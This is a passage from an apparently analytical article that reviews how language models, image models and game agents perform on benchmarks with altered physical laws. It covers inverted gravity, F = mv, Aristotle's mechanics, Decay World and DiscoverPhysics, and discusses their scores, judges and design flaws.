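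The researchers then examined the answers that scored below 60. GPT-5.5 had drifted from the premise in 14.5 per cent of its weak answers, compared with 30.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and between 35.5 and 38.8 per cent for the other four models. These are shares of weak answers only, so the rates across all answers could be quite different. A grader from the same developer may also have favoured GPT-5.5. Even so, some answers drifted from the premise although every question stated it. Gaps in the causal chain were more common than drift for every model, so accepting the premise was not the main difficulty.

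Wang and colleagues took their questions from public sources, including the *What If* series by the *xkcd* cartoonist and a forum where writers work out the details of invented worlds. These sources presumably contain many careful answers about strange physics. A model trained on them may have learned how people answer such questions, which would make the inverted room more familiar to it than the car-wash comparison implies.

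### Published prompts with altered gravity

Some published tests change gravity, but none tests everyday advice with a hidden constraint. Others require a model to discover unfamiliar laws from experiments, as in *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), or to apply stated laws, as in Zhang's test. Both skills differ from noticing what an errand requires.

Besides the prompt with doubled gravity, Pei and colleagues wrote one in which gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square. A planet moves twice as far from its star, and the model has to give the new force. The correct answer is an eighth of the original force, whereas the ordinary law would give a quarter. This is a better question than the one about the ball and the feather, because a model that recites the answer from the ordinary law gets it wrong.

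The prompt also asks what happens to the planet's orbit, which is less clear because it depends on the planet's speed. If the planet keeps its original sideways speed, it escapes. If it has half that speed, it can circle the star at the new distance. Textbooks discuss inverse-cube forces, so even this imagined world isn't new. One model's answer cited Bertrand's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about which forces produce closed orbits.

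The main text states that no model was perfect on the counterfactual physics prompts and that this confirms models fall back on real physics. But five of the nine large models have full marks in the reports in the paper's appendix: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.89. These scores do not support the claim that all leading models lacked the ability. The prompt with doubled gravity is missing from the full list of prompts, so it probably did not count towards the scores. Claude Opus 4.1 graded the answers, including its own.

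*Com²* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about what happens next if a coin floats away in zero gravity. The options are that it lands on a table, hits an experimental device, rolls back into the person's hand or falls to the ground, and the expected answer is that it hits the device. The question never mentions a device, but a model can still find the answer by rejecting "lands", "rolls" and "falls" as words that go with gravity, without reasoning about where the coin drifts. A floating coin could bump into a table as easily as into a device.

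The coin question is one of 500 counterfactual questions, many of which change events instead of physics. Xiong and colleagues do not report results for it alone. The 16 models scored between 47.2 and 73.4 per cent across all 500. Training to reason at length didn't help. Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.4 per cent, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on it, scored 64.6 per cent.

The researchers suspect overthinking, but problems with the answer key may partly explain the result. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions from chains of events that the tested models did not see. People scored 92 per cent on a sample from the main set, but they could see the underlying event graphs, so their score doesn't show that the questions have clear answers without those graphs. All the models are also now old.

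*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that draw pictures from a description. Its 198 simple prompts cover 33 rules and include variants in which gravity points left, right or up. Sideways gravity is also a useful variant for the cup prompt, because swapping "up" and "down" no longer gives the answer.

Ten image models scored between 0.19 and 0.61 under the ordinary rules and between 0.07 and 0.53 under the altered ones. There is no separate score for gravity. The drop was often small. FLUX.2-dev went from 0.53 to 0.52, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 both times. Models that score low under the ordinary rules have little room to get worse, so the small drops are weak evidence that they can follow a new rule.

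The larger part of the study tests separately whether a model can follow a changed rule and whether it can work out the consequences. It has 1,092 scenes, each with three prompts. The first describes the ordinary world, the second changes a law and describes the result, and the third changes the law without describing the result. For example, if a person steps into a swimming pool whose surface is infinitely strong, the model has to infer that the person would stand on the water. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the best model, Nano Banana Pro, averaged 0.93 on the ordinary scenes, 0.76 when the prompt described the result and 0.67 when it did not. FLUX.2-dev averaged 0.83, 0.48 and 0.29.

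Scores fell from the ordinary scenes to the altered ones partly because of how the pictures were scored. Lei and colleagues set a model's altered scores to zero whenever its ordinary picture of the scene scored below 0.5, and they gave the judges stricter instructions for the altered pictures. Neither choice affects the fall from 0.76 to 0.67, because both kinds of altered prompt were scored the same way. The same comparison would suit the cup question. Stating in the prompt that the closed end must be on the ceiling side would show whether a model that fails has trouble inferring the condition or using it.

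The closest match to the inverted room is in *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), which adapts a copy of Angry Birds, a video game in which players fire birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. In some levels, gravity pulls upwards and platforms stop the objects from flying away. The designers made sure that every solution had to account for the changed gravity, and that each inverted level needed a different solution from its ordinary counterpart, as the cup question does.

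People usually noticed the change in the first inverted level, and by their third and fourth attempts they passed 92 per cent of the levels. None of the 11 game-playing programs passed more than 3 per cent, even in the second half of a run of 40 inverted levels, and the best of them fired at random.

These programs were not language models, and their failure is poor evidence about reasoning. Gamage and colleagues supplied a tool that calculates where to aim under ordinary gravity. Several programs adapted to other changes, such as a new wind, but kept using the tool when gravity reversed, so their shots followed the wrong path. A language model could likewise reason soundly about the inverted room and still fail because it called a physics calculator built for ordinary gravity.

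## What models do in worlds with other physical laws

The inverted-gravity prompt states its law, so a model only has to apply it by working out what follows in a new case. In other tests, which omit the law, the model has to discover one that explains a set of observations, and several candidates often fit.

Tests in which a model must discover a law are harder, partly because in most of them the model must also apply it. A model that finds the right law half the time, and then applies it correctly nine times out of ten, passes 45 per cent of such tests (0.5 × 0.9). A low score therefore doesn't show that the model would fail if the prompt stated the law.

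### Three worlds described in everyday language

In June 2026, Zhang tested whether language models could discover the laws of three worlds whose physics differs from ours. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every world five times, for a total of 15 trials per world. The models read 10 or 12 observations in everyday language and were not shown the law behind them.

Each trial had four stages. The model proposed rules to explain the observations, then rewrote them precisely, specifying when each rule applied. It used the rewritten rules to predict what would happen in five new situations, then reviewed its own work for errors. Each stage ran in a new session that received only the final answers from earlier stages, so the model couldn't rely on reasoning it had left out of those answers.

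The first world replaces Newton's second law, F = ma, with F = mv. A force there sets an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so a block stops the moment someone stops pulling it. Under a steady push from rest, a block in this world travels twice as far in 20 seconds as in 10, whereas under Newton's law it would travel four times as far.

The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics. Heavier objects fall faster, smoke and flames rise by nature, and a cart stops because nothing is pushing it. This theory probably appears many times in models' training data, mostly as an example of a mistake. The challenge for a model is to reason within the theory without correcting it.

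In the third, Decay World, the directly measured state of every closed system shrinks by 1 per cent a second. The rule covers a pendulum's swing, a sealed cup's temperature, a top's spin and an orbit's radius. The observations rule out friction and other ordinary causes.

To pass a trial, a model had to succeed at the first three stages, including all five predictions. In the first two worlds, its rules also had to form a compact, well-organised set. The models passed 6 of 15 trials in the F = mv world, 6 in Aristotle's and none in Decay World.

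GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five F = mv trials but failed three because the rules also had to be organised, and its rules were repetitive or poorly connected. If only the physics counted, the total for that world would be 9.

Zhang's trial-by-trial results also let us separate discovery from application. The table groups the trials by whether the model's rules passed both of the first two stages and counts the trials in each group in which all the predictions were right.

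| World | Trials with correct rules | All predictions right | Trials with faulty rules | All predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 9 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Decay World | 3 | 0 | 12 | 1 |

In the F = mv world, the models applied the law correctly whenever they stated it correctly. This is good evidence that they could reason from an unusual physical law, at least one with a simple formula.

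The models also made the right predictions in five of the six trials with faulty rules. Zhang reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro fell back on F = ma in four of its first-stage answers, yet it got every prediction right in three of those trials. Since F = ma would have given different predictions, the faults in those rules were probably narrower than Zhang describes. An answer could fail the first stage by leaving out one condition or using one banned word.

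GPT-5.5 passed four of its five trials in Aristotle's world, and some of that success may come from knowing the history of physics. One question describes a feather in a chamber with no air, and the expected answer is that such a chamber cannot exist. None of the 12 observations mentions empty space. A model could reason that things fall faster through thinner substances, so their speed through no substance at all would be absurd, but it is more likely to give the expected answer if it recognises the theory as Aristotle's.

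### Banned words and familiar concepts

Zhang also told the models not to use certain physics words, such as "friction" or "energy", in any form in their first-stage answers. Using a word to say that it did not apply also broke the rule. The Decay World list was the longest, with more than 20 words, and the models seem to have largely obeyed it. Zhang gives reasons for the eight first-stage failures in that world, and none is the use of a banned word.

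The list of banned words for Aristotle's world included "density". Claude Opus 4.7 called some objects "denser" in one trial and wrote "heavier per equal volume", which is what density means, in another. Zhang treats both as modern physics that a word check would miss. "Denser" looks like a plain breach, because the list covers other forms of each word and Zhang's examples of failing answers include "less dense". "Heavier per equal volume" isn't a clear case of a model evading the ban, because it appeared at the second stage and the published ban covers only first-stage answers.

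The phrase shows that the model could express the concept without its usual name, "density". If the explanation had depended on memorised wording, avoiding that word should have disrupted it. But learned concepts and shortcuts both survive rewording, so banning the word "ladder" from the inverted-room question about the ceiling bulb wouldn't stop a model from advising someone to climb.

It is less clear that the concept was out of place. Someone who had never studied physics could watch a stone sink and a piece of oak float, and conclude that the stone is heavy for its size. Zhang also counts as a leak Claude's statement that it would not silently bring in the standard answer about a feather and an iron ball. Claude had remembered the ordinary answer but was trying to set it aside, as reasoning about another world requires.

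### The wrong quantity decays

Decay World produced errors of a different kind. One observation describes a weight on a spring whose swing shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds. This matches a loss of 1 per cent a second:

10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 cm.

A physicist might assume that energy is what decays. The energy of a spring is proportional to the square of the swing, so the swing is proportional to the square root of the energy. If energy fell by 1 per cent a second, the swing after 100 seconds would be

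10 × √(0.99¹⁰⁰) = 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.05 cm.

The observation therefore rules out energy as the quantity that falls by 1 per cent a second. Assuming that it was energy would also change some of the predictions the models had to make.

| Question | Decay World's rule | If energy lost 1 per cent a second |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum released at 10°, after 30 seconds | 7.4° | 8.6° |
| Flywheel spinning at 200 radians a second, after 100 seconds | 73 | 121 |
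| Tea at 400 kelvin, after 60 seconds | 219 kelvin | 219 kelvin |

The mistake doesn't show in the tea example because thermal energy is roughly proportional to absolute temperature. The fourth numerical question was about a marble in orbit.

Across the 15 trials, the models made 60 numerical predictions. They got 37 right and gave the wrong ratio in 23, but never predicted a change in the wrong direction. Zhang reports that the wrong ratios came most often from treating energy as the quantity that decays. In the F = mv world, none of the 45 numerical predictions had this kind of error.

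Zhang concludes that the models understood the direction of change but could not calculate its size under the new rule. The perfect score on direction is weak evidence of understanding, because most of the observations describe something shrinking or slowing down, and a model could predict a decline without finding the rule.

A wrong ratio may also come from a wrong rule rather than a misapplied correct one. In 12 of the 15 trials, the rules had already failed at an earlier stage, and the model based its predictions on its own rewritten rules. The other three trials had correct rules throughout but failed at the prediction stage. This suggests that models can state this law and still calculate with another one, though three trials is a very small sample.

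The orbit question may also have more than one reasonable answer. The expected radius falls from 1 metre to 0.55 metres in 60 seconds, since 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55. But another observation describes a moving sphere that steadily loses speed. If a model treats the marble's motion as decaying in the same way, its angular momentum falls by 1 per cent a second. The radius of a circular orbit under ordinary gravity is proportional to the square of the angular momentum, so it would shrink to

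0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30 metres.

The observations show that an orbit shrinks but not how fast, so they don't rule this out. Up to 15 of the 23 wrong ratios could come from the orbit question, because every trial included it.

### How far to trust the totals

The pass rates are uncertain because each world had only 15 trials. If we treat the trials as independent samples, 6 passes out of 15 is compatible with a true rate between about 16 and 68 per cent, and 0 out of 15 is compatible with a rate of up to about 22 per cent. Each of the three models had only five trials per world, so their ranking within a world could easily change with more trials.

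Zhang, the study's only author, designed both the worlds and the criteria for passing. Zhang fixed the criteria and prompts before collecting the data and published the responses, so other researchers can check the judgements. The totals for the first two worlds come from a second round, in which the prompt also asked for the smallest possible set of rules. That instruction raised the number of passes, so the models could do more than their results with the original prompt showed.

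Two AI judges, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, graded every answer. A person reviewed their disagreements if these exceeded 25 per cent, which happened in all three worlds. In the first reviewed round for Aristotle's world, the person sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes. The person sided with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 disputes for F = mv and 12 of 18 for Decay World, so neither judge was reliable alone. The GPT judge sometimes reported banned words that were not in the answer, or objected to words that were not banned. The review would miss any mistake that both judges made.

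In 22 of the 30 trials with an error in the first three stages, the model's final review reported no error. Asking a model to check its answer about an unfamiliar world is therefore a weak safeguard.

### Finding laws by experiment

Scientists can run new experiments when their observations fit several laws, but Zhang's models could not. Models can do so in DiscoverPhysics, which Wiemann and colleagues published in May 2026. It has 22 simulated worlds in which particles move under unusual forces. In one, the force switches between attraction and repulsion over time, and in another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones.

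The model chooses where to place test particles and how fast they start, and the simulator returns slightly noisy measurements of their motion. After at most 16 rounds, the model submits an explanation in words and a program that calculates how particles move. A model passes a world only if it meets both of these criteria:

- On particles it has not seen, the program's average squared error in position is less than 10 per cent of the variance of the particles' paths.
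- The explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1 against a scoring guide written by experts, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

The second criterion matters because a wrong law can predict well enough to pass a test of predictions alone. In one world, the force weakens more slowly with distance than it would under an inverse-square law. Qwen3.5-397B submitted the textbook inverse-square law anyway. After the testers fitted the law's strength to the data, its predictions were almost exact, but the explanation scored only 0.5.

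Eleven models each tried every world five times. The last two columns give the percentage of worlds passed in a single attempt and the percentage passed at least once in five attempts.

| Model | Average explanation score | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 26.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
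| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The best model passed half the worlds when given five attempts at each, but only about a quarter when given one. Both leading models ran at their default reasoning settings, so they might do better with more reasoning.

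The two strongest models failed mainly in worlds with hidden structure, such as several types of particle, invisible matter or an extra dimension. In one world, the fixed particles belonged to three types, two attracting the test particles with different strengths and one repelling them. In all ten attempts, the two models treated every particle as having the same effect. In the world with invisible matter, no attempt included hidden sources. Claude Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration near the particles 6.7 times as large as the visible matter could explain, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

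These failures resemble failed constraint inference, since the model has to infer something that nobody has mentioned. Other failures came from poor experiments. In one attempt at the world where the force changes over time, Claude Opus 4.7 detected the change and then measured over longer periods to find the pattern. In another attempt at the same world with the same tools, it concluded early that the force was constant and measured only over intervals too short to reveal the change.

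Some attempts failed after the model had found the law. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 identified the force in four of its five attempts, but its programs gave bad results when a particle passed straight through the centre. The two strongest models did worse than some others at explaining this familiar world, so unfamiliar physics wasn't the only cause of failure.

Wiemann and colleagues describe the worlds as unusual but deliberately chosen, and several use laws from real physics. One uses a force that Hideki Yukawa proposed in 1935, which weakens with distance faster than a simple power law. A model could succeed there by recognising the signs of a known law in the data, which takes skill but is closer to diagnosis than to inventing a theory.

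The judge belongs to the same family as the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.7, and could have been biased towards it. But the judge gave GPT-5.5 higher explanation scores with 2, 4 or 8 rounds of experiments, and Claude overtook it only at 16, so a simple bias is unlikely to explain the ranking.

### Changing the law and removing the labels

Two other tests vary how much a model's knowledge of physics can help. NewtonBench, by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, alters known laws in 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics. According to Wiemann and colleagues, the altered laws keep the same general form as the real ones, so knowing the real laws helps a model guess the form but gives it the wrong details. They report that leading models reached roughly 30 per cent accuracy on the complex tasks, and that even slight noise in the measurements halved performance.

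*PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the real law and removes information about the situation. Three models had to find the equations behind 97 physics problems by choosing values for the variables and observing the results. At the first level, the model saw a description of the situation and the meaning of each variable. The next levels removed the description, then the meanings, and finally the usual symbols, so that *m* for mass became a label such as "var_1". The table shows the percentage of equations found.

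| Model | Full information | No description | No meanings | No usual symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 49.5 | 36.1 | 30.9 |
| o4-mini | 62.9 | 41.2 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7 | 20.6 | 21.6 | 12.4 |

All three models found about half as many equations without the labels as with full information. At the first level, a model can derive the equation from the description using the principles of physics, with little need for the experiments. Without the description, it has to find the equation from numbers alone. Because the two versions require different skills, the drop doesn't satisfy the premises of the performance-gap argument, and the lost half shouldn't be read as memorised answers.

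Without a description or meaningful symbols, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini still found more than a quarter of the equations, and in these cases they ran two to three times as many experiments as with full information. But for problems with at least ten variables, they succeeded only with full information.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores are not directly comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues limited its answers to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and allowed the other models 50,000. All three models date from early 2025, so these results are better evidence of the value of context than of what current models can do.

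### Newer models and improved agents

Later work suggests that some of the DiscoverPhysics failures came from how models conducted their experiments. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes a model keep several competing laws in a structured form. The model chooses an experiment for which the laws predict different results, records each prediction before seeing the result, and revises the laws whose predictions were wrong. The model receives no further training.

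| Model | Method | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Ordinary | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | EvoSCM | 38.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Ordinary | 7.3 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | EvoSCM | 56.4 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 34.8 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | EvoSCM | 43.8 | 72.7 |

These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The paper describes DiscoverPhysics as having 22 worlds, but every five-attempt score is a multiple of 1/11, so the tests probably used only the 11 public worlds. GPT-5.5 also scored lower here with the ordinary method than it did in the original study. Within the table, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than GPT-5.5 with the ordinary method, and EvoSCM raised the scores of all three models.

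The large gains for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 show that these models could contribute to a correct discovery when the system organised their work. The choice of experiments mattered a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the chosen experiments with random ones, GPT-5.5's explanation score fell from 75.1 to 47.5 per cent, slightly below its score with the ordinary method. The improved scores are for the whole system, and a person who simply describes a strange world to GPT-5.5 would not have that system's help.

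In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) tried another method, in which a model practises and writes notes about what worked. The notes raised Claude Sonnet 5's explanation scores from 0.52 to 0.85 in one DiscoverPhysics world and from 0.58 to 0.92 in a second. The practice runs seem to have come from the same worlds as the test runs, so the notes could have recorded the law itself. In the first world, simply retrieving earlier runs raised the score to 0.82. The gains may therefore reflect remembered discoveries as much as better experiments.

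The same researchers also tested puzzles that follow ordinary physics, such as dropping a ball onto a catapult to throw another ball at a target. With the notes, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the two hardest puzzles rose from 6 to 100 per cent and from 0 to 76 per cent. Chandra and colleagues point out that a model can know the laws of physics and still be unable to predict such a system reliably. In one catapult puzzle, raising the drop point by half a unit moved the landing point by 5.7 units. A model that has accepted the new law of a strange world may likewise make a wrong prediction because the calculation is difficult.

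One experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes close to separating the discovery of laws from their application. The small model Qwen3.6-35B passed none of the worlds by itself, even with five attempts at each. When it was given the structured laws that GPT-5.6 Sol had developed, it passed 39.9 per cent of the worlds with one attempt and 63.6 per cent with five. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same five-attempt rate with the ordinary method.

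Qwen3.6 could therefore use laws that it had been unable to find. The supplied laws included explicit equations, which the model could copy into a program that calculated the motion. The result doesn't show that the model could work out how such a law would affect an everyday errand.
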